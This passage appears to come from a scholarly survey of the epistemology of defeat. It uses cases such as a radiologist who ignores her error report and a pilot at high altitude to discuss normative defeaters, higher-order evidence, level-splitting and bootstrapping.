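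Comesaña accepts the consequence that McGrath wants to avoid. He thinks a person can be justified in believing that a wall is red while also being justified in believing that a red light is shining on it. If she believes she learned the colour by looking, the light defeats her belief that the wall is red, because she has reason to think that belief came from a faculty working in poor conditions. If she doesn't believe she learned it that way, he thinks the light is irrelevant.

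He supports this with a case of forgetting. You once learned that there is a beetle in a box, but you can't remember whether you saw it or touched it. If you now get reason to believe that you didn't see it, you should conclude that you must have touched it, and keep believing that it is there. Comesaña adds that it doesn't matter how quickly you forgot. The case shows that evidence against one possible source need not damage a belief if another good source remains possible. It applies less well to someone looking at a wall under a red light, who can hardly be in doubt about how she knows its colour.

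### Animals and small children

The views diverge most over creatures that have beliefs but don't think about where they come from. On Sturgeon's condition, such creatures cannot suffer undercutting defeat. Comesaña accepts that infants and animals can rationally believe that a wall is red without having the concept of seeing, so learning about the light would not count against their beliefs. Melis says that unreflective agents can suffer rebutting defeat but not undercutting defeat. His idealised agent doesn't change this, because she differs from the real one only in having no misconceptions about the belief's origin, and an idealised toddler would presumably still lack the concept of a source. On McGrath's view, by contrast, a child or an animal that can draw inferences can have those inferences undercut without thinking about its own mind.

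Psychologists have begun to test what children and animals can do. Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, point out that a young child who looks for a toy in a red box and finds it empty stops believing that the toy is there. She does this well before she is five or six, and until that age children struggle to give reasons for what they believe. Responding to evidence that a source is unreliable requires more, because the child has to identify what she learned from that source and judge it likely to be misleading. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, treat this ability as a key test of whether animals can reflect on their reasons.

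Blakey and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, gave such a test to two-year-old children, dogs and pigs. According to *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, two people indicated which of two screens hid a reward. One was always right and the other was right half the time. The researchers hoped that, after being misled repeatedly, the subjects would infer that the second person was unreliable and be less willing to follow that person when both began to use a new signal. Neither the children nor the animals became more selective in this way.

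Chimpanzees did better in a different kind of test, reported by Schleihauf and colleagues (2025) in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*. According to 404 Media's *Chimps are capable of human like rational thought breakthrough study finds*, the researchers gave the animals a strong clue that a box contained food and then undermined it. For example, a box that had rattled turned out to contain a stone, or what had looked like food turned out to be a picture. The chimpanzees were more likely to switch boxes when the clue was undermined than when it wasn't. In Popular Science's *Chimpanzees shock biologists with rational thinking*, Schleihauf says that the animals seem to have tracked the evidence their beliefs rested on.

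A chimpanzee might do this by thinking about its own beliefs, but McGrath's account allows a simpler explanation. If the chimpanzee inferred from the rattle that there was food in the box, the stone gives it reason to stop making that inference. The chimpanzee has to connect the stone with the rattle, but not with anything in its own mind. The result therefore counts against holding both that undercutting always requires thoughts about one's own beliefs and that chimpanzees have no such thoughts, but it does not show which of these claims is false.

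### Substantive and structural undercutting

Tiozzo's division between two kinds of rationality suggests that both sides may be right, because they are talking about the loss of different things. A structural undercutter makes a person's beliefs incoherent. In his example, someone holds three beliefs at once:

p is true.

The source of my justification for believing p is q.

There is something wrong with q.

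Structural undercutting requires a belief about the source, as Sturgeon says, because without that second belief the other two do not clash. A substantive undercutter removes the support that a person's reasons give her belief. For this, she needs only an available reason to believe that something is wrong with the source or with the way she formed the belief. She does not need an opinion about what the belief is based on.

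This fits the case of the teacher who read the essays fairly. If she comes to believe on a whim that fondness swayed her, her beliefs no longer fit together, but her reasons for ranking her nephew first are as good as before. If her sister shows her the record of his victories and she dismisses it, her beliefs fit together, but she may be responding badly to her reasons.

The milk taster is harder to classify. Her beliefs are coherent, since she thinks she judged by taste and has doubts only about smell. Whether she has reason to believe that something is wrong with her source depends on how we describe the source. She has reason to believe that something is wrong with smell, which is her source. But she has no reason to believe that whatever she relied on was faulty, because all her evidence suggests that she relied on taste. Tiozzo's formula fits either description. On the first, substantive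 undercutting works as Pollock thought, and she has lost her justification. On the second, a person needs some reason to connect the warning with her own belief, as Casullo proposed. The distinction between two kinds of rationality does not show which description is right.

Unreflective subjects escape structural undercutting because they have no beliefs about their sources, but Tiozzo holds that they can still suffer substantive undercutting, unless they cannot interpret the evidence at all. He does not find this exception worrying, because a creature without such basic abilities would also be unable to form rational beliefs. But a child can form rational beliefs before she can interpret evidence of unreliability. A two-year-old who looks into an empty box and stops believing that the toy is there has responded sensibly to her evidence, even if she can't yet work out that the person who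 sent her to the box is unreliable.

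## What if the agent failed to notice what it should have noticed?

Ruth is a radiologist who reads X-rays of injured wrists. Two weeks ago her hospital sent her a report on her error rate. For the report, two specialists re-examined a sample of her work and concluded that four in ten of the fractures she reported last year were not there. Ruth knows the report is in her inbox, but she refuses to open it because she finds such things tiresome. This morning she sees a hairline fracture on an X-ray and concludes that the patient's wrist is broken. She is right, and she read this image well.

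None of the views considered so far clearly counts against Ruth's belief, because she doesn't know what the report says and hasn't begun to doubt her conclusion or her ability to spot fractures. Yet her confidence seems faulty, like that of a pilot who was trained to check her altimeter but never does. Philosophers who believe in normative defeaters can say that Ruth's belief has already lost its justification because of what she ought to have found out.

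### Two meanings of "normative defeater"

Lackey coined the term "normative defeater" for a doubt or belief that a person ought to have, given evidence she already has. In her example, an optometrist who is usually right mistakenly tells Alice that her eyesight is almost completely unreliable. Alice refuses to believe him, for no good reason, and on her way out she sees a car accident. Lackey holds that Alice ought to believe her eyesight is unreliable, and that this belief defeats her belief about the accident just as it would if she held it.

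This would fit Ruth if she had read the report and dismissed it. Since she hasn't read it, the other use of the term applies, which covers evidence that a person lacks but should have had. Sanford Goldberg has developed this idea most fully. As Graf (2025) explains in *The No Defeater Clause*, Goldberg starts from what people are entitled to expect of one another as inquirers, which may depend on their professional duties. Ruth's patients can expect her to know roughly how often she is wrong. Goldberg also holds people strictly liable for the evidence they should have had, so that evidence counts against their beliefs even if they took reasonable care.

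A person isn't obliged to find out everything she could. Graf illustrates this with a variation on Harman's example of the unopened letters. You can read a letter that is on your desk, and you ought to. You could get hold of one on a colleague's desk but needn't, and you can't read one that is still at the post office. Ruth's report is like the letter on your own desk.

Graham and Lyons agree that evidence a person has and ignores can defeat her belief, but they see no need to appeal, as Lackey does, to a duty to believe something. The optometrist's statement already weakens Alice's grounds for believing that the accident happened. They add that sometimes there is no such duty. Edwina phones David to say that it is raining outside, and he believes her. Then Fiona, whom he has no reason to trust less, phones to say that it isn't. David should stop believing that it is raining, but it would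 be wrong for him to believe that it is dry. Lackey could answer that David ought to have a doubt, since her definition covers doubts as well as beliefs. Her definition would then fit the case, but the doubt would add little to the effect of Fiona's call.

Ruth's case is harder to explain in this simple way, because the contents of the report are not among her evidence.

### Can a person protect a belief by not listening?

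*Defeat and proficiencies* (Kelp 2022) gives the best argument that evidence still counts when the agent fails to notice it. Kelp borrows from Lackey the case of a scientist whose experiments strongly support a hypothesis. A female colleague discovers a serious flaw in the experiments and tells him, but he is a sexist who never believes what women say, so he keeps his belief. Kelp takes it as clear that the belief is no longer justified. The scientist knows what his colleague told him, so he is ignoring evidence he has.

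Now suppose that the scientist stops listening to women altogether, so when his colleague describes the flaw, he takes in nothing she says. Kelp argues that the scientist can't protect his belief by becoming a worse listener, so if it was unjustified when he heard her and dismissed her, it must also be unjustified when he tunes her out. Kelp tells a similar story about a racist teacher who asks the class a question. A black student raises a hand in plain view, but the teacher doesn't register it and concludes that nobody wants to answer.

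The same reasoning seems to apply to Ruth. If reading the report and dismissing it would leave her belief unjustified, it would be odd if she could keep the belief justified by not opening the report.

The argument won't persuade a defender of the subjective view, who denies that the scientist's belief was defeated in the first version. Others can resist it too, because it assumes that behaving worse can't leave a person with a better-supported belief. Someone who thinks justification depends only on the evidence a person has will say this happens whenever people avoid bad news. On this view, which is uncomfortable but consistent, the scientist who stops listening is a worse inquirer, but his belief is better supported because he has less evidence against it.

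### Graf's cases

Graf wants to explain such cases while keeping the evidentialist idea that justification depends on a person's evidence. He first sorts them by whether the person has the defeater or merely has it available to her, whether something else defeats the defeater, and whether she formed her belief carefully or carelessly. Alice's case is one of the eight possibilities.

Another example, which Graf takes from Hilary Kornblith, is Pete, a physicist who presents his pet hypothesis at a conference. He pays so little attention to his critics that he never hears a devastating objection.

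Michael and Caroline both believe that we taste sweetness mainly with the tip of the tongue. They learned it at school, seem to remember testing it as children, and have looked it up in an old biology textbook. The belief is a common misconception. Michael could have discovered this with a quick internet search. A professor once told Caroline that the belief was false, but she can no longer recall this.

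Carl and Sarah are careless but lucky. Carl tells someone that his colleague Hao is in town because he remembers seeing her on campus. With a moment's thought, he would recall hearing that she was about to go on holiday, and he would suspect that he had seen her twin sister. But he also has a deeper memory of Hao herself saying that she was staying in town all summer. Sarah believes a tabloid column without checking whether the paper is reliable. The paper is unreliable, but she happened to read a reliable columnist.

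Graf tests several rules against these cases. Under one rule, the verdict depends on whether the evidence the person has supports the belief. A broader rule also includes the evidence available to her. Under a third, the verdict depends only on whether she believed responsibly.

| Case | Evidence the person has | Evidence she has or could get | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice dismisses the optometrist | Not justified | Not justified | Not justified |
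| Pete doesn't hear his critics | Justified | Not justified | Not justified |
| Caroline can't recall the correction | Not justified | Not justified | Justified |
| Michael hasn't come across the correction | Justified | Not justified | Justified |
| Carl doesn't search his memory | Justified | Justified | Not justified |
| Sarah doesn't check the tabloid | Justified | Justified | Not justified |

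In the two remaining cases, a careful person's belief has a defeater that something else defeats, and all three rules count the belief as justified. Graf thinks that only the responsibility rule is right in every case. His conclusion depends on his intuitions about the cases, and those about Carl and Sarah are open to dispute. Carl did see Hao, and his evidence as a whole supports believing that he did, so one could think that he was careless and still had a justified belief.

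### The higher-order evidence clause

The responsibility rule says little until someone explains what being responsible involves. Graf's answer is that it consists in having and using higher-order evidence about one's own situation. He states this as a condition on a person S who believes a claim p:

S's belief that p is undefeated if and only if

(a) S has some higher-order evidence, E_H, sufficient to support the claim that the total relevant evidence, E_TOTAL, on balance supports p; and

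(b) S properly bases the belief that p on E_H.

E_TOTAL contains everything bearing on p that S has or that is available to her. On most theories of defeat, a belief is justified as long as no defeater turns up. Graf's clause instead requires every justified belief to have some positive higher-order support. His example is a doctor who bases a diagnosis on a blood test. We expect her to have learned in her training that such tests are reliable, and to have some record of interpreting them correctly. If she makes the diagnosis without relying on anything like that, Graf thinks we may blame her even if it is correct.

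The clause yields the same verdicts as the responsibility rule. Caroline and Michael checked their belief and relied on the result, so it stays justified despite the correction they missed. Carl and Sarah relied on no such check. Yet the clause remains evidentialist, because it makes justification depend only on what evidence the person has and how she uses it. The available evidence she lacks matters only as part of what E_H is about. Graf concludes that nobody is obliged to possess any particular piece of evidence except the higher-order evidence itself.

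He also denies that the clause is too demanding for children and animals. The higher-order evidence has to make it likely that the total evidence supports p and has to help cause the belief, but the believer need not be conscious of it or know what it supports.

The clause's implications for Ruth depend on her track record. Suppose this is her tenth annual report and the first nine were excellent. She has strong evidence that, whatever the tenth says, the evidence as a whole supports her reading of the X-ray. If she relies on that record, her belief is undefeated under the clause. Now suppose she is newly qualified and nobody has checked her work before. She knows there is an unread report on her accuracy and has little idea what it says. She probably fails condition (a), even if the report is full of praise. On Goldberg's strict liability view, by contrast, whether her belief is defeated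 depends on what the report says.

The verdict on the experienced Ruth is a problem for Graf. Ruth has plenty of higher-order evidence and uses it, yet she seems irresponsible because she still refuses to read a report that her patients can expect her to read. A person can therefore have such evidence without being responsible. Graf could appeal to condition (b) if Ruth's confidence came from vanity rather than from her record, but nothing in the story requires that.

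The wording of condition (a) also causes trouble, because it requires only that *some* higher-order evidence be sufficient. Suppose the experienced Ruth reads in the tenth report that four in ten of the fractures she diagnosed were not there. She still has the nine good reports, which by themselves support trusting her. Read literally, the condition would leave her belief undefeated even after she read the tenth report. Graf presumably means that her higher-order evidence as a whole must support the claim. On that reading, the condition also gives a sensible result for Aisha. The warning about her altitude doesn't affect her figures, but it undermines her evidence that she has handled them correctly.

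### Processes and abilities the agent could have used

Reliabilists think a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, so they can't simply say that defeaters are evidence. Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is defeated if the person had another reliable process available and would not have held the belief if she had used it.

Graham and Lyons describe two counterexamples by Bob Beddor. In one, a woman sees a tree. She can reliably predict what a sceptic would advise, and she usually follows such advice. If she had used this ability, she would have stopped believing in the tree, but intuitively her belief is justified. In the other, someone hears a good reason to doubt one of her beliefs from a reliable person whom she irrationally distrusts. Nothing that person says could change her mind, so no process available to her would have removed the belief,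 but intuitively it is defeated.

Graham and Lyons conclude, against Goldman, that defeat depends on what the person would have had justification to believe if she had used the other process, whatever she would in fact have gone on to believe. They call this having a warrant. A person has a warrant for a claim if a suitable process available to her would be likely to deliver that claim, using only states she is already in. Her belief is defeated if she has a warrant for thinking that it is false or that her grounds for it are inadequate.

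This account restricts the process to states the person is already in, so that owning an unopened encyclopedia doesn't justify someone in believing everything in it. Ruth can read, but the report's contents are not yet in her mind, so under the same restriction they don't defeat her belief.

The case would be different if she had read the report last winter and forgotten it. Graham and Lyons imagine a man who believes that he has never owned a weapon, although his parents gave him some throwing stars for a birthday in the 1980s. If he would remember them after three seconds' thought, his belief loses much of its justification. If he would remember them only after concentrating for a long time and watching a few ninja films, it loses very little. So they can say that defeat comes in degrees, depending on how easily the person could have noticed the problem.

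Kelp's own theory belongs to virtue epistemology, which treats a belief as an attempt to reach truth or knowledge and counts it as justified if the attempt is competent. He compares believing to archery. If you learn that a strong wind is blowing from the right and still aim straight at the bullseye, your shot is no longer competent, however steady your hand. Once you know about the wind, the shot falls outside the range of the ability you are using.

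Kelp explains how missed evidence can defeat a belief by introducing proficiencies, which are abilities whose function includes producing successes when certain conditions trigger them. Seeing is a proficiency because its function is to give us knowledge of what is in front of us when we look. This function includes taking in information. When the racist teacher looks at the class and fails to register the raised hand, his sight is not taking in information as it should. It would be proper for him to have the information, so it defeats his belief even though he lacks it. Simion (2024) argues in *Resistance to Evidence as Epistemic Malfunction* that resistance to evidence is, in general, a malfunction of a person's cognitive capacities.

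Kelp's theory works well if somebody reads Ruth's error rate aloud at a meeting and she doesn't pay attention. It is less clear how the theory applies if the error rate is in a message she hasn't opened. She takes in the subject line, which is all she can see, as she should. Her failure is choosing not to open the message and investigate further. To account for that, Kelp would need a proficiency for seeking out information as well as one for taking it in. Otherwise, Ruth can protect her belief by leaving the message unopened, which is hard to accept given Kelp's argument that the scientist can't protect his by not listening.

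### Intellectual responsibility

Choices of this kind are central to Ye's *Higher-Order Defeat and Intellectual Responsibility*. She discusses George, an intellectually lazy man who believes that second-hand smoke is harmless. He remembers hearing from a reliable source, years ago, that a good deal of research had confirmed it. He would know better if he had paid slightly more attention to the news. His belief fits the evidence he has, but Ye thinks it is unjustified because he holds it irresponsibly. In her view, people hold a belief responsibly if they do what we can reasonably expect of them to make sure they believe it if and only if it is true.

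Ye uses this idea to explain higher-order defeat in general. A judge receives strong but misleading evidence that the defendant in his next case is a former lover who cheated on him. He can't tell whether lingering affection or resentment would sway him, so he can't be confident of ruling justly. He would be irresponsible to stay on the case, even if he would have been fair. Ye thinks that Aisha is in the same position once she has read the altimeter. Ye's general condition is that a person has propositional justification for a belief only if someone in her evidential situation could, in principle, hold it responsibly. Someone who knows the pilots' record can't responsibly stay confident, whether or not she admits that the warning applies to her.

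Groundless doubts have a different effect. If Aisha is flying low and decides out of paranoia that she can't trust her sum, it becomes irresponsible for her to rely on it. But another person with the same evidence and no paranoia could responsibly hold the belief, so Aisha's propositional justification survives. Ye says she should give up the paranoid thought rather than the belief.

Ye also counts evidence of any kind of unreliability as higher-order evidence, including evidence that a person gathers information badly. A tired doctor may reason correctly from the symptoms he has noticed and still have reason to fear that he has missed an important one.

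On Ye's view, Ruth's belief is unjustified for the same reason as George's. It is less clear whether Ruth also lacks propositional justification. Someone with exactly her evidence knows that there is an unread report and could responsibly open it. But that would give her new evidence, so it isn't a way of holding the belief on the evidence she has now. Perhaps a colleague who planned to open the report at lunchtime could responsibly trust her own reading until then. If so, Ruth has good enough grounds for her belief, and her fault lies in how she holds it.

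### Bad inquiry and unjustified belief

Many philosophers would accept this account of Ruth's conduct but deny that it affects whether her belief is justified. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman distinguish current-state justification, which concerns what to believe given the evidence one has now, from methodological justification, which concerns which methods to adopt given one's goals. George has the first kind and lacks the second. Ruth is likewise a bad inquirer, and perhaps a bad doctor, but the image shows a fracture and she has no evidence that she misreads such images. In *Against normative defeat*, Nottelmann (2021) similarly argues that normative defeat would be more bizarre than people realise, and that the supposed examples are really cases of lucky or undeserved justification.

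Most philosophers who accept normative defeaters assume that these must be available. Suppose that a fault on the hospital's server erases Ruth's report before anyone reads it. On that assumption, the evidence no longer counts as a defeater because she can no longer get it, and her belief becomes justified again. This result is strange, because it is hard to see how a computer fault she never hears about could improve her grounds for thinking that a wrist is broken.

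Graf replies that Pete's failings are not merely professional, because they make the way he forms beliefs less reliable and distort the evidence he ends up with. This shows that his failings matter epistemically, but Conee and Feldman could accept that and still say that Pete's belief fits the evidence he has, even though he gathered it badly.

Ye replies that the distinction can't explain higher-order defeat, because the warning makes Aisha's belief unjustified even if she used no bad method in the past. Ye is right, but this doesn't help with George or Ruth. Like other objectivists, Conee and Feldman would explain Aisha's case by the evidence she has now, and they would reserve methodological justification for people who didn't look.

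A comparison makes their position more attractive. Suppose Ruth and another radiologist, Omar, make the same mistakes, and neither knows there is a report. Omar's report was lost through no fault of his own. Ruth's secretary deleted hers, following an instruction Ruth gave years ago and has forgotten. They now look at the same X-ray with the same evidence. Ruth is to blame for her ignorance and Omar is not, but a surgeon who learned what the reports said would want somebody else to check both readings, because the surgeon is worried about how reliable the radiologists are, regardless of blame.

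The objection is weaker when the person knows there is something she hasn't read. Ruth, as first described, knows that the report exists and that it concerns her accuracy. That is already higher-order evidence, although it doesn't point clearly in either direction. If she also avoids the report because she suspects it is bad, she has some evidence against herself, and even Conee and Feldman can count it. Many real cases of looking away are probably like this, since people seldom work hard to avoid information they expect to be welcome.

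### Agents that cannot notice

Ruth could easily have opened the report, but it is harder to say that someone should have noticed a problem she was unable to notice. Sturgeon argues that how a person may rationally change her mind depends at least partly on her first-person ability to keep track of how rational her thinking has been so far.

Suppose you believe there are apples in the fridge and infer, trivially, that there are apples or oranges. Then you look and see no apples. Logic allows you to conclude that there are oranges, but that would be foolish, because you remember that your only reason for believing "apples or oranges" was your belief that there were apples. The same inference would be sensible if your partner had told you he had bought one or the other.

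Sturgeon imagines Una, who is like other people except that she can't think about her own mind. She believes things because of how they look, but she doesn't know that she does. When the apples turn out to be missing, it is rational for her to conclude that there are oranges. In Sturgeon's polling case, too, she should keep believing that the neighbourhood is mostly Republican when she learns about the coins, because she can't connect them with how she formed that belief.

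These verdicts are hard to believe, but Sturgeon means them to cover only agential rationality, the kind for which the thinker herself deserves credit. Inspector Clouseau, the bungling film detective, always ends up with plenty of evidence for whatever he believes, but only by a fluke, so his beliefs are rational in a way that does him no credit. Similarly, Sturgeon allows that Una's belief about the neighbourhood may be irrational in a sense that doesn't reflect badly on her.

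The other theories differ in how much allowance they make for such a person. Ye asks what a "somewhat" idealised person could responsibly believe on the same evidence. Someone too drunk to draw a simple conclusion still has justification for it, because a sober person could draw it. By the same reasoning, a pilot too short of oxygen to see what her altitude implies has lost her justification. Ye doesn't say whether the idealisation may give people concepts they have never had, so it is unclear whether Una has lost hers. On Kelp's theory, the pilot has a proficiency that is working badly, so there is still something she ought to take in. Una never had the relevant proficiency, so nothing in her is malfunctioning. Graf's clause seems stricter with Una than Sturgeon is, because it doesn't require people to understand what their higher-order evidence supports. If news of the coins makes it unlikely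 that the total evidence supports her belief, then the belief is defeated under the clause, although she can't see why.

If Una worked as a radiologist, her patients would expect her to learn from her error rate, but she would be unable to. It would be unfair to tell her that she should have noticed the problem. The hospital should have noticed it, and would have good reason not to operate based on her readings until someone else had checked them.

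## Could the belief stay justified despite the warning?

Some philosophers deny that the warning makes Aisha's belief unjustified. They think the figures for the tank and the distance still determine what she should believe about the fuel. They may nonetheless object to her flying on. But if they are right, the belief's justification doesn't depend on whether she notices the warning, dismisses it or misses it.

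### Can rules for belief allow for every warning?

Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that higher-order defeat is hard to fit into any set of rules for belief. She starts from the common idea that a belief is justified when it comes from following correct rules, such as believing what one sees or what follows from things one knows. A person can follow such a rule perfectly while having strong evidence that she has not, as Aisha does when she gets her sum right at a dangerous altitude. So anyone who thinks the warning defeats her belief has to add a second condition on justification, that she has no strong evidence that her reasoning went wrong.

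If both conditions hold, Aisha may be required both to believe that she has enough fuel and not to believe it. Her figures haven't changed, so the rule she used still applies, and it seems that she ought to believe it. If she also ought to suspend judgement because of the warning, some other correct rule must require that.

Writing exceptions into the rules doesn't remove the problem, because further evidence can call for further exceptions. Lasonen-Aarnio considers the rule that one should believe what one seems to see unless there is reason to think that appearances are misleading in the circumstances. Suppose someone watches snow fall but has misleading evidence that she has taken a drug that makes people misjudge how things look to them. This isn't evidence that appearances are a poor guide to the weather, so the exception doesn't apply, and by the rule she should still believe that it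 is snowing. One could add an exception for such drugs, but she could then get evidence that she has misapplied the amended rule or that it is wrong, and it would need amending again.

Another remedy is to rank the rules, so that "suspend judgement if you have strong evidence that you reasoned badly" outranks "believe what follows from your figures". A further rule must then set the ranking for each situation, and Aisha could have evidence that this ranking is mistaken, or that people in her state get it the wrong way round. Either no evidence can defeat the ranking rule, or a higher rule must specify when evidence defeats it, and that rule needs a higher one in turn.

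One could also accept that Aisha faces a dilemma and does something irrational whatever she believes. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks this should disappoint defenders of higher-order defeat, who hold that Aisha ought, all things considered, to suspend judgement. They would still have to rank the rules to show that suspending judgement is at least the lesser fault.

The last option is a single rule, which Lasonen-Aarnio calls the Über-rule, that specifies the rational response to every possible situation. It already takes every possible warning into account, so nothing can override it. To test the idea, she imagines that you are looking at a chart of the rule's verdicts when an oracle, whom you have every reason to trust, tells you that the verdict for your present situation is wrong. This looks like another warning that the rule failed to allow for. She grants that a defender could say that the rule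 gives no verdict in such situations. Her more serious objection is that nobody could state or use the rule. It would be an endless list of cases with no useful pattern, but philosophers who explain justification by rules usually expect the correct ones to guide people towards the truth.

She concludes that the faulty assumption is that such warnings always call for revision. In her view, it can be rational to hold a belief and also rational to think that the belief is a mistake. She sees no contradiction in this, because the belief that one ought not to do something can be false even when one should hold it.

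### Replies to the regress

Skipper answers that the exceptions can go on forever without making the rules useless. In *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*, he imagines Suzy, who knows that p and that if p then q, and infers q from this. A reliable source then wrongly tells her that she has taken a drug that impairs even simple deductive reasoning. Skipper proposes that she should follow the rule of inference she used unless some correct rule requires her to believe that it is incorrect or that she is likely to misapply it. This one layer of exceptions is enough for Suzy to see that she should give up her conclusion. She would need further layers only if she got evidence against the amended rule, and Skipper thinks that in such strange cases there may be no definite answer about what she should believe.

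He also denies that a theory with two conditions on justification faces a dilemma. On such a theory, following a correct rule isn't sufficient for rationality, so a correct rule can recommend a belief that the person isn't obliged to hold. Once Suzy has the warning, the rule of inference still recommends believing q, but she no longer ought to believe it. This seems right, because the dilemma arises only if every correct rule creates an obligation whenever it applies, and anyone who adds the second condition rejects that assumption.

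Conee (2021), in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, rejects the demand for guidance. He argues that an account of what makes beliefs justified doesn't have to help anyone form justified beliefs, just as an account of what knowledge is doesn't have to help people acquire it. He also argues that the story of the oracle is flawed. Suppose the chart lists a proposition as one you are justified in believing, and the oracle denies that you are. If her denial is a defeater, then you are not justified in believing the proposition in that situation, and a correct chart would not have listed it. Conee compares this with a correct list of simple propositions that you are not thinking about. Supposing that you read an entry wouldn't refute the list, because a proposition you are reading doesn't belong on it.

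Conee reports a related point from Darren Bradley, who defends the all-purpose rule. The oracle's testimony is new evidence, so the rule can be right about what you were justified in believing both before and after she spoke. Conee agrees, but he thinks the story is harder when she speaks about the very situation her testimony creates.

A warning can also apply to every attitude a person could take. In one of Conee's cases, a trusted source tells someone that, because of a drug, whatever attitude she takes to a forecast of rain is almost certain to be unjustified, especially if she believes it. Conee says that she should withhold judgement, because people are justified in withholding judgement when they have no undefeated evidence either way. Withholding needs no support, so a warning cannot defeat it by removing its support. He acknowledges that this agrees with part of Lasonen-Aarnio's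 conclusion, since the person is justified in withholding judgement despite strong evidence that she is not. But he makes this exception only for withholding, and still holds that warnings of any order can defeat beliefs.

The regress is therefore a problem mainly for people who want both unlimited defeat and rules that anyone can follow. Someone could hold that the altimeter defeats Aisha's belief but that defeat stops at some higher level. Lasonen-Aarnio can then ask why some rules are immune to warnings but the one Aisha used for her sum isn't. The natural answer is that pilots at high altitude often go wrong when they try to do sums but seldom when they try to heed an altimeter. But that answer judges a rule by what happens when people try to follow it, whereas Lasonen-Aarnio was asking what the correct rules require.

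Disagreement among able philosophers is evidence against the principle of higher-order defeat, so such evidence need not come from an oracle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sam, who accepts the principle and then gets good evidence that he was wrong to. The principle implies that he should stop believing it. Once he stops, he no longer seems to have a reason for stopping, so he returns to the principle, and the evidence again gives him reason to abandon it. Elga escapes the loop by exempting such principles from defeat, on the ground that our most basic ways of forming beliefs must support their own correctness. Christensen holds that Sam should go on following the principle even while he rationally doubts it. This breaks the loop, but it leaves Sam with beliefs whose rationality he doubts, so Christensen has to accept that epistemic akrasia is sometimes rational. That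 concession is awkward for anyone who defends higher-order defeat by arguing that epistemic akrasia is never rational.

### Which of the two beliefs should go?

Lasonen-Aarnio is a level-splitter. She holds that Aisha's belief about the fuel should follow her evidence about the fuel, and that her belief about her reasoning should follow her evidence about her reasoning. On this view, Aisha can be justified in thinking, "I have enough fuel, but my evidence probably doesn't support that." Timothy Williamson, Brian Weatherson, Allen Coates and Ralph Wedgwood have defended similar views.

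Michael Titelbaum also thinks that Aisha should keep her belief about the fuel, but on the view he calls "right reason", she should not doubt that the belief is rational. He assumes that epistemic akrasia is irrational. If her situation requires her to believe that she has enough fuel, then concluding that rationality forbids this belief would make her akratic, so she can't rationally draw that conclusion. In his words, "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality". He allows that people can be rationally unsure which situation they are in, as when Aisha wonders whether she misread a gauge, but he denies that she can be rationally mistaken about what her situation requires.

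Titelbaum uses the same enkratic requirement that others use to argue that the warning defeats Aisha's belief. But on the wide-scope reading, the requirement doesn't settle whether she should give up the belief or the judgement that it is irrational. To show that she should give up the judgement, Titelbaum must also claim that her evidence still requires the belief about the fuel after the warning, which is the point in dispute. His view also has an uncomfortable implication about the pilot in the next plane, who reads the same altitude but makes a mistake in her sum. If both women dismiss the warning because they trust their arithmetic, they reason in the same way, yet his view counts only Aisha as rational. Defenders of right reason accept this because only Aisha's sum is right.

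For Titelbaum, accepting the warning can only make Aisha less rational. Her belief about the fuel stays rational if she never looks at the altimeter, but if she looks and concludes that her evidence does not support her answer, she has made a rational error and should give up that judgement. On Tiozzo's subjective view, the same judgement would defeat her belief about the fuel.

On level-splitting, whether she sees what her altitude means doesn't affect the justification of her belief about the fuel. But it may still affect whether she is justified in trusting her reasoning. Her altitude is ordinary first-order evidence about whether she can do sums reliably at the moment, and it remains open whether simply having that evidence makes her trust unjustified or whether she must first see its relevance.

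It is hard to explain how a fact about Aisha could bear on the fuel, and this difficulty gives both views some support. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that evidence about one's reasoning is sometimes directly relevant to the question one is reasoning about. If a researcher's hypothesis is that people rarely make mistakes with statistics, news that she has misread her own data counts against it, because she is one of those people. Schwarz sets such cases aside as ordinary evidence. He finds it hard to see how the warning could be even indirectly relevant in the remaining cases.

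### Ten flights without a check

Sophie Horowitz argues that if epistemic akrasia is rational in a case like Aisha's, then so is an absurd way of proving one's own reliability. Suppose that Aisha makes ten flights, does a different fuel calculation on each, and gets the same warning every time. On level-splitting, she may stay 0.99 confident of each conclusion. She also remembers reaching it, so she may be 0.99 confident that she got it right. If the flights are independent, the probability that she was right all ten times is, by her own lights, about 0.9:

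0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

A pilot who is right half the time would manage this about once in a thousand attempts:

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

Aisha therefore seems entitled to conclude that thin air doesn't affect her, even though she has never checked any of her answers against the fuel left in the tank. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because she uses her conclusions as evidence that the reasoning that produced them is reliable.

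The objection is serious, but it doesn't favour Titelbaum over the level-splitters. Aisha can compile the same record if she stays 0.99 confident of each answer and doesn't doubt that it is rational. The problem comes from her undiminished confidence in the answers, whatever she thinks about their support.

One way to resist Horowitz's argument is to show that akrasia is sometimes rational. Williamson's example is a clock with a minute hand and no markings. Chloe sees the hand pointing at about 20 minutes past, but she can't be sure of the exact minute. Suppose that, wherever the hand is, she should be 0.4 confident of the true position and 0.3 confident of each of its two neighbours, and that she knows this. The hand is in fact at 20. So she should be 0.6 confident that it is at 19 or 21. If it really is at 19 or 21, however, she should be only 0.4 confident of that claim, since the positions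 19 and 21 are too far apart for her to take both seriously. Her best estimate of how confident she ought to be is therefore

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

She thinks it more likely than not that the hand is at 19 or 21, but she estimates that her evidence supports less than 50% confidence in that. Even so, she seems to have made no mistake.

Horowitz accepts that akrasia can be rational in cases like this, because the evidence in them is "falsity-guiding". Chloe's evidence supports "19 or 21" most strongly when the hand is at 20 and the claim is false, so she has good reason not to match her confidence to her estimate of what the evidence supports. Aisha has no such reason, because her gauges and maps are a good guide to whether she has enough fuel. If she is confident that she has enough, she should expect her evidence to support that.

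Weatherson, John Hawthorne, Yoaav Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio reply that Horowitz's condition is too narrow and that akrasia can be rational in other cases. Some of their opponents, including Smithies and Skipper, say that Chloe can't be rationally uncertain about her evidence in the way the story requires. If the clock case is possible, the enkratic requirement needs exceptions and Titelbaum's argument is less secure. But an exception for the clock case doesn't make it sensible for Aisha to count ten unchecked answers as ten successes.

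### Justified but unreasonable

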